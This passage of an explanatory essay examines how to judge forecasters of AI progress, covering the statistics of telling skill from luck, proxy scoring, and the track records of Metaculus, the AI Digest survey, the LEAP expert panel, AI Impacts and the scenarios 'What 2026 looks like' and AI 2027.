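Halving B's error therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart. It would take 336 questions if B said 60% instead of 50%, and about 1,340 if B said 65%. Few people have answered that many questions about AI.

### Questions that resolve together

The figure of 84 assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rise and fall together. One strong new model can settle questions about mathematics, coding and video games within a week, and a pause in training can delay all of them. If the differences between A's and B's scores have an average correlation of ρ across questions, n questions carry as much information as

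n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 84 questions are worth only about nine. Asking more of them hardly helps, because the formula never gives more than 1/ρ, which here is ten. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 520 questions to match 84 independent ones.

These correlations also reward gambling. Suppose next year is equally likely to be fast for AI, with 80 of 100 questions resolving to Yes, or slow, with only 20 doing so. A forecaster who can't tell which is coming says 50% on every question and scores 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 80% on every question scores 0.16 in a fast year and 0.52 in a slow one. The gambler averages a much worse 0.34, but has an even chance of finishing well ahead. In a fast year, anyone who treated the 100 questions as independent would put the gambler's lead at nearly four standard errors and mistake one lucky guess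 for skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) similarly warns that a good score on a forecasting benchmark need not reflect good forecasting, partly because entrants can game the benchmark.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on how the two forecasters disagree. If A expects faster progress than B on every question, a single surprise can decide the comparison. If A expects faster progress than B in mathematics but slower progress in robotics, a general speed-up helps A on some questions and hurts A on others. Asking fifty questions a year for ten years would also probably reveal more than asking 500 in one year.

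### Why the top of a leaderboard overstates skill

People reach the top of a leaderboard through both skill and luck, but only skill carries over to the next season. In a group of 1,000 equally skilled forecasters, average Brier scores would differ only by luck. If each forecaster's luck is independent and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, which is the standard error of A's lead over B after 84 questions, the top scorer will finish about 0.065 ahead of the average. That lead is bigger than A's real advantage over B.

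Forecasters who lead one season through both skill and luck tend to keep only part of their lead in the next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If scores in the two seasons have a correlation of 0.4, someone who finishes two standard deviations above the mean in the first will, on average, finish about 0.8 standard deviations above it in the second. The smaller figure is the better guide for someone choosing whom to trust about AI.

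A leaderboard with many entrants also needs a stricter test than two standard errors. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems and people as forecasters. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters that were given the prediction-market price on some questions. If all 527 had been as good as the market, about 12 would have beaten it by two standard errors through luck. Dominus found that 442 did worse than the price, and that none beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Some may still have had skill beyond the market's, because forecasters who start from the same price tend to make similar forecasts, and small differences take thousands of questions to detect.

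Forecasters can also stop at a flattering moment. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes Bob, a hypothetical brilliant forecaster who stays on a platform only long enough to support his boasting. His record looks much like that of an average forecaster who quit after a lucky run. In 100 fair coin flips, a player who bets on heads every time has a 92% chance of being ahead at some point. A record is more convincing if the forecaster committed in advance to a number of questions or an end date.

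### Evidence that skill persists

If leaderboards reflected only luck, one season's results would not predict the next. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. *Book Review* (2016), a post about Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, and that accuracy correlated at 0.65 from one year to the next. By luck alone, only about 2% would have made the top 2% again.

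But the project also changed the superforecasters' working conditions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the organisers put them in elite teams, whose members shared news and questioned each other more than members of other teams did. Working in these teams may explain some of the lasting accuracy reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Mellers and her co-authors concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

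The 515 people who worked alone are therefore better evidence about individual skill. Their standardised Brier scores on one random half of their questions had a correlation of 0.74 with their scores on the other half. Atanasov and Himmelstein report weaker correlations between forecasters' ranks in different seasons, at 0.37 between the second and third and 0.44 between the third and fourth. They take this to mean that measures of skill become less reliable with time.

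Another possible cause of part of the drop is that random halves of the same seasons share the same luck. For example, someone who habitually predicts no change will do well on both halves if the world happens to be quiet. The season-to-season figures are a harder test and a better guide to how far to trust a 2026 record in 2027.

Rankings by profit in the project's prediction markets were less stable, with correlations between seasons of only 0.25 and 0.18. A record of accurate probabilities is therefore better evidence of skill than a record of profits. Skill also persisted in a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. People's scores on different sets of questions correlated at 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

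Some apparent evidence of persistence is much weaker. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the top 500 and bottom 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open and found that the gap between them lasted for years, but it ranked them by their average scores. People chosen for a good average over several years will tend to look good in most of those years, even if they were only lucky. A fair test would choose forecasters by one year's results and check them on the next year's. Most evidence on persistence comes from geopolitics and economics rather than AI.

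### Finding good forecasters sooner

The Good Judgment Project could identify superforecasters within a season because it asked over 100 questions that resolved in about nine months. Organisers of a tournament on AI may have to wait much longer, so researchers have looked for other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several. In the table, a higher figure means a closer link with accuracy.

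| What is known about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast on other questions | 0.60 |
| Changes forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updates forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Score on intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Has an advanced degree | About 0 |
| Rates own expertise highly | 0.00 |

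The most visible traits, such as degrees and confidence in one's own expertise, were useless for identifying skilled geopolitical forecasters. This suggests that credentials are a poor way to choose AI forecasters, although expertise may matter more for technical questions about AI than it did for geopolitics.

Tests can estimate people's forecasting skill before they have made any forecasts. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) suggests saving time by choosing each person's next test based on their earlier results. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute that predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings. That would mean a correlation of at least 0.77, slightly higher than the correlation between two halves of a real record. This result is surprisingly good for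 a test and worth checking on questions about AI over several years.

The most promising shortcut for telling skill from luck is to measure how close a forecaster is to the crowd. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues showed how to score forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A proxy score replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast. If the crowd says 68%, A says 70% and B says 50%, A's proxy score is 0.02² = 0.0004 and B's is 0.18² = 0.0324. The difference of 0.032 is close to A's true advantage of 0.04, and it is available from the first question. A comparison based on the outcome would have given +0.16 or −0.24. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* also makes the point that chance in outcomes adds error to any measure of skill that relies on them.

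In a test that compared pairs of forecasters using Good Judgment Project data, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was also more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time, versus the 50% expected by chance.

Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2025) combine both kinds of score in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, scoring forecasts against the outcome on resolved questions and against the crowd's forecast on open ones. If only 15 of a tournament's 100 questions have resolved, an ordinary leaderboard leaves out the forecasts on the other 85, while Full Accuracy Scoring uses them all. Organisers can therefore find skilled forecasters sooner, while most outcomes are still unknown. This advantage should shrink as more questions resolve, because the crowd's forecast will be standing in for fewer outcomes.

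Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis supports combining accuracy scores with proxy scores. Proxy scores on one half of people's questions improved predictions of their accuracy on that half, even when their accuracy on the other half was already known. The support isn't fully independent, because Atanasov worked on both studies and on the original proxy scores.

Awarding prizes for proxy scores also creates a bad incentive, because people can win by guessing what everyone else will say. One variant asks them to predict the answers of a group with a good record instead. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a randomised trial of this with 1,284 participants. Researchers told one group that they would earn most by predicting superforecasters' answers, and this group was significantly more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. But Lehmann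 considers the evidence for scoring without outcomes sparse and weak overall, and recommends scoring against the truth whenever it is available.

A more basic problem is that the crowd can be wrong. If the crowd forecast is 50% but the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 50% gets a perfect proxy score, while one who correctly says 70% is penalized. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that proxy scores may be of limited use for finding accurate people with unusual views. The scores may work well for removing poor forecasters from a panel on AI, but someone who correctly expected much faster progress than everyone else would rank near the bottom until the outcomes were known.

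## How group forecasts of AI progress have scored

The reliability of proxy scores depends on how well the crowd behind them forecasts, and anyone who quotes Metaculus's date for AGI is also trusting a crowd. Outsiders can check how much to trust crowds on AI, because the outcomes of several groups' forecasts are now known. Most of these forecasts covered only about a year.

### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus

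In 2023 a critic looked up the "Artificial intelligence" questions on Metaculus's public track-record page. On those that had resolved to Yes or No, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so the critic concluded that the crowd's forecasts about AI were close to random.

Metaculus replied that this category held only a small part of its AI questions. Its researchers combined four categories and found 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts. On this set the Community Prediction scored 0.207, averaged over the time each question was open. The researchers also examined 88 questions whose answers were numbers or dates. They scored these with the CRPS, rescaled to be roughly comparable with the Brier score, and compared the crowd with a flat forecast, which treats every value in a question's range as equally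 likely.

| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (always 50%, or a flat forecast) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction combined the same forecasts in a second way. It gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, because averaged forecasts are usually too close to 50%. Lower scores are better in both columns. The Community Prediction's error was 17% below the baseline on yes-or-no questions and 44% below it on numerical ones.

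The researchers then simulated the scores that a perfectly calibrated crowd might have got. They assumed that each of the 64 questions would independently resolve to Yes with a probability equal to its average Community Prediction, and drew random outcomes many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207. Metaculus argued that a perfectly calibrated crowd could easily have got the real score, so nobody could use it to dismiss the forecasts as chance.

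This result is good evidence against the claim that the crowd was badly calibrated, but not against the claim that its forecasts contained little information. A crowd that said 50% on all 64 questions would have passed the same test if half the events had happened. The researchers also treated the questions as independent, but questions about AI are often related, so real scores probably vary more than the simulated ones.

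Always saying 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. About 37% of the yes-or-no questions in the critic's category resolved to Yes. Someone who knew this rate in advance and said 37% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. Metaculus's track-record page showed a score of about 0.126 across all topics at the time, so the crowd's AI forecasts were much less accurate than its forecasts in general. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, which may explain some of the gap.

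The numerical questions are better evidence for Metaculus. When the researchers resampled the 88 questions to see how much the score could vary by luck, they found less than a 0.1% chance of the crowd doing as badly as the flat forecast. But most people who know the subject should beat a flat forecast, because it gives an absurd value at the edge of the range the same chance as last year's figure. Metaculus also acknowledged in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. The CRPS penalises overconfidence less than the log score, which Metaculus itself uses.

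Metaculus staff wrote the analysis, and a reader who wanted to reproduce it pointed out the conflict of interest. The staff referred the reader to the platform's data interface and offered to share their code, which they had not yet published. Neither side's set of questions was obviously correct. Metaculus's wider set covered AI laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields as well as AI abilities, and the researchers themselves warned that a good record across all of these might not carry over to any particular AI question.

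The scores from 2023 are also old, and the crowd now has newer AI systems to forecast. Anyone can recalculate them by filtering the track-record page for AI questions, but the timing of the forecasts matters. For example, 22 forecasters answered a later Metaculus question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Their last estimate was 42.4%, and the result was 40.7%. That is very close, but they could update until late in the year, when much of the answer was already public, which made this an easier test than forecasting a year ahead.

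### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, set that harder test around the end of 2024, when it invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers of 421 respondents.

The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

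Five questions were about the best scores by any AI system on benchmarks related to AI research. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that sharply raised the best scores on two of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
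| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0, and 1 is a standard set by human experts, so the respondents correctly expected AI to pass the experts' standard. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have missed by about 30. That baseline is easy to beat, because no change was never a serious possibility. Extending each benchmark's past trend would be a harder test, but FrontierMath was less than two months old and had hardly any trend to extend.

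The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch found two likely mistakes. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks sounded instead of how fast scores had been rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

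On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents' forecasts were instead too high. They reasoned that companies were competing hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch thinks these arguments were broadly right but can't fully explain why the best score stopped near 81%. Together, the models Epoch had run had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved all of those. Faulty problems in the benchmark may also have held scores down, although Epoch doubted this.

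The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck, because a different mix of answers from before and after o3 came out would have been less accurate. The median answer from before o3 was about 30% below the result, while the median from afterwards was about 10% too high. Combining the two groups gave a forecast of 40%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast after o3 came out.

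The results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. OpenAI's own testing put o3 at 24% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, which decided the final result, measured it at no more than about 19%. Epoch runs FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI and has since revised the benchmark, which now has 295 problems in its main set and 43 in a harder one. A score from 2026 therefore shouldn't be used to judge a forecast made for 2025.

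Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of the ranges contained the answer across the five benchmarks and two questions about revenue and public concern. The share varied from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Seven questions are too few to call the group well calibrated, because a surprising result on one question affects everyone who answered it.

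### Risk levels that OpenAI assigned itself

The survey also had four yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. In the 2023 version, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by one level during 2025.

| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
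|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so that question has no answer. On the other three questions, the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions that all depend on one company's decisions are weak evidence of the group's skill, but the results undercut any claim that it was good at forecasting risk.

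The weapons question accounted for most of the group's poor score. A model met OpenAI's criteria for "high" if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued convincingly that models would not invent new threats, but they paid too little attention to the second criterion, which Epoch judges that GPT-5.2 met. Epoch also cites research in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help with such work.

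### Revenue and public concern

Respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low even though the group was unusually optimistic about AI.

Part of the shortfall came from the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from Epoch's starting point. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest is because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, faster than the median respondent expected.

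Confusing annualised revenue with the year's total could also have produced low forecasts. Epoch read respondents' 33 explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the total, and 22 didn't specify. Ajeya Cotra, who came third on the survey's leaderboard with a revenue forecast of about $17 billion, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question. She thinks she reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure, so the mistake probably didn't change her answer.

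The last question was about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public. Epoch suspects that many people picked a small round number, so the error may not reflect much reasoning.

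### Short and long timelines to AGI

Epoch compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The respondents with later dates did very slightly better on the five benchmarks, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

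People who expected AGI sooner also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still put AGI decades away, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes human work difficult. Epoch gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades off. His main disagreement with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is about what benchmark scores mean for real work.

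People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast 2025 as well as those who expected it sooner, so the year's results support both groups' dates equally. This counts against what the AI Futures Project calls a naive reading, that high-level machine intelligence is on course for 2030, the median date for the group as a whole, because the group was about right on benchmarks.

Lifland decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. Colleagues of his who were listed by name finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Most of the questions had public numbers as answers, which limited his room for favouritism, but an organiser with no colleagues in the contest would have been better.

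AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on the same topics of benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It closed to new forecasts on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. The results will be a valuable comparison because respondents knew how the 2025 group had gone wrong. If they raised their revenue forecasts only because the 2025 ones were too low, they could easily overshoot.

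### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP began with 339 experts, chosen as people officials might consult. Few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but on two of them AI has reached or come close to the forecast level before the forecast date.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from November and December 2025 of the best score on the benchmark's hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% before the institute published these forecasts, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, more than double the median forecast.

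A commenter on the results pointed out that the error looks smaller when counted in problems. The hard set had only 15, so 14% means about two problems and 33% means five. When the institute asked the question, no model had solved more than one, but the leading models had solved three between them. Forecasters could have seen that a model combining their strengths would already score 20%. But solving five problems instead of one was still a big jump, and the median expert had expected it to take five years.

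The other question uses METR's task horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. When the round started on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

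Checks made before the end of 2026 can only reveal forecasts that were too low, and some of the panel's other forecasts for that year may still prove too optimistic. But the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three benchmarks in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

A group's median also doesn't show how well its best forecasters did. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

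LEAP also had trouble with starting points. In one question, the organisers told panelists that AI assisted 2% of work hours in the United States and asked for the figure in 2030. The researchers who produced the 2% estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast, 18%, was nine times the figure panelists were given but only about four times the revised one. If AI assists 30% of work hours in 2030, some of the panel's error will come from the starting figure the organisers supplied, much as it did with revenue in the AI Digest survey.

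### The AI Impacts surveys

The AI Digest survey defines high-level machine intelligence the same way as AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The combined answers of the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would translate as well as an amateur translator by 2024, and that it would write a high-school essay good enough for high grades by 2026. Chatbots could do both by 2023. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do this by the end of that year.

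Three milestones are too few to show whether the researchers were too cautious, since a date given a 50% chance should be too early about half the time and too late the other half. The split between software and robots is still suggestive, and a single average for "AI progress" would have hidden it.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which took place before ChatGPT's release. The size of the change suggests that many researchers had not expected the progress they saw, although the two surveys had different respondents. Several milestones in the 2023 survey, such as an AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, have median dates around 2028. Because AI Impacts publishes combined answers, readers will be able to score the group's forecasts when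 those dates arrive, but not the forecasts of individual researchers.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

Early Metaculus forecasts tended to overestimate progress on benchmarks and other measures of AI ability. Among yes-or-no questions resolved before the 2023 dispute, 41 were about whether some development in AI would happen by a deadline. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. If those probabilities had been right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would have happened only about 2.5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, and some developments failed to happen for mundane reasons, such as nobody attempting the task in time. On 16 numerical questions from the same period, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight.

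Since then the larger errors have been underestimates. The AI Digest group was 20 points too low on Cybench and 13 too low on OSWorld, with one overestimate of 7 points, and LEAP's median expert was far too low on programming. But Cotra, who took part in the AI Digest survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3. Raising every forecast of AI ability would therefore have helped LEAP's median expert but made most of Cotra's forecasts worse.

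Revenue is a single result from a single year, but optimists about AI underestimated it by a very large margin, even allowing for the outdated starting figure. The result also conflicts with a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cited by Epoch, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue grew faster than either group expected. However, revenue measures what customers will pay, and they may pay for a tool before it has made them more productive.

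Forecasts of social effects have mostly been too high. Public concern about technology rose by about 0.2 percentage points in 2025, when the median respondent had expected a rise of about 1.6. McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, shows a similar gap for jobs. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. About half that share now report that it did. The proportion expecting cuts in the coming year has still risen, to 39%. They may be right this time, since AI systems have improved, but the previous overestimate is some reason to discount the figure.

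LEAP's members have also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Good forecasters should change their minds when they see new evidence, so the rise doesn't prove that the first ratings were too low, and nobody can score either set before 2040.

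## How published AI scenarios and individual predictions have been graded

In a survey, everyone answers the same question with a number, so the organisers can score the answers with a formula. Many of the best-known predictions about AI are instead stories or short lists, and few include probabilities. To grade a story, someone has to split it into claims, then decide how much each claim counts and how to score claims that were partly right.

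Each of these choices can change the result. For example, one sentence in a 2021 story about AI predicts that the biggest models of 2023 will have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. Suppose three of these four details were right. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim would call it partly right and score it 50%, while a grader who splits it into four claims would score it 75%.

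### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

The sentence comes from *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), which Daniel Kokotajlo published more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He later became the lead author of *AI 2027*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible, but he still expected events to diverge from his quickly.

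An outside grader checked 35 of the essay's claims about 2022–2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Kokotajlo scored 67% on 35 claims, with full credit for 19, half credit for 9 and none for 7. The grader's own totals were 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, and a commenter who noticed the mistake wrongly gave the number of claims as 37. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell each year, as one would expect when each year's story builds on the one before.

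The grader also rated how hard each claim had been to predict, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. The claims Kokotajlo clearly got wrong were all fairly ambitious, with ratings of 3 or higher. But the grader chose these ratings in 2025, when it was hard to remember how surprising a popular chatbot would have seemed in 2021. Some of the claims were also very loose, such as one that "the hype is building" in 2022.

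Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). His most impressive prediction was probably that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering. He expected them to build "bureaucracies" of several AI agents that call on one another and review each other's work, and companies now build systems much like this. He also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, but expected them in 2024, two years later than they came. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of the time, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

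His biggest miss was predicting a vast increase in AI propaganda from 2024 and, by 2026, a split in which Western liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He now says he was probably wrong, though he is still unsure how much influence bots have. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. The outside grader counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make AI-relevant chips, but none could make the most advanced ones.

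Other claims were right about the result but wrong about the method. Kokotajlo correctly expected AI agents that could use a computer and browse the web in 2025, but he thought companies would build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He would get full marks for this prediction only from a grader who ignored the method.

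### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and contains many more numbers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each measurable prediction, it estimated a "pace of progress". If AI takes twelve months to make the progress that the scenario fits into six, the pace is 0.5, or 50%. Unlike a simple count of hits, this measure distinguishes a prediction that comes true two months late from one that never comes true.

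The scenario's accuracy varied a lot. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach that valuation in June.

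The authors' main estimate is that progress went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The mean across the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The mean is higher than the main estimate because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To keep these seven from dominating, the authors combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. They argue that most of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive lies in how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and that they can track capability directly.

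This is a good reason, and the choice made their own scenario look less accurate. It also affects the dates readers take away. *AI 2027* puts the "takeoff", the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), in 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and end in December 2027.

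| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The predicted end of the takeoff therefore shifts by almost a year depending on how the 15 results are averaged. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which in their model delays the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

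One of AI 2027's predictions is unclear because the published graph of how METR's task horizon would grow contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph and 104% of the pace that the underlying model implied. The 104% figure is better for judging the model, but the 66% figure is better for judging the published prediction, because the graph was what readers saw in April 2025.

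The speed-up that AI gives to AI research had the lowest result, at 17%. The blog Second Thoughts (2026) argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the figure was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the speed-up at the start.

For example, suppose the scenario predicted that the speed-up would grow from 1.2 times to 1.5 times in a year, and the authors later estimated that it grew from 1.05 to 1.25. It rose two-thirds as much as predicted (0.20 / 0.30), but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, it rose only a sixth as much (0.05 / 0.30). The first fraction measures how fast AI is getting better at helping researchers, and the second how close it has come to the level in the scenario. Lifland also said that nobody can observe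 the speed-up directly, so the authors' figure is an educated guess, and the number that matters most to the scenario is one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%. They removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and skipped one about the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the removed SWE-bench prediction had been well behind schedule, so part of the rise from 65% may come from the change in the list rather than from faster progress.

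Their biggest error in August was on public attention to AI, measured by a survey that had shown no increase. In the comments, one of them suggested that they should perhaps have left this category out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a fair point about dates for AGI, but it is still risky for authors to drop their worst category after seeing the result. One reader opposed judging public attention by impressions, and said the survey deserved more trust than the authors' sense that interest had grown.

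They also conceded that the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looked like a miss, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. But they said the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was basically right. The measured gap is about seven months in the version on the AI Futures Project's blog and about four in a copy on the forum LessWrong, yet the verdict hardly changes. Without a margin of error set in advance, it is hard to know what gap they would have called wrong.

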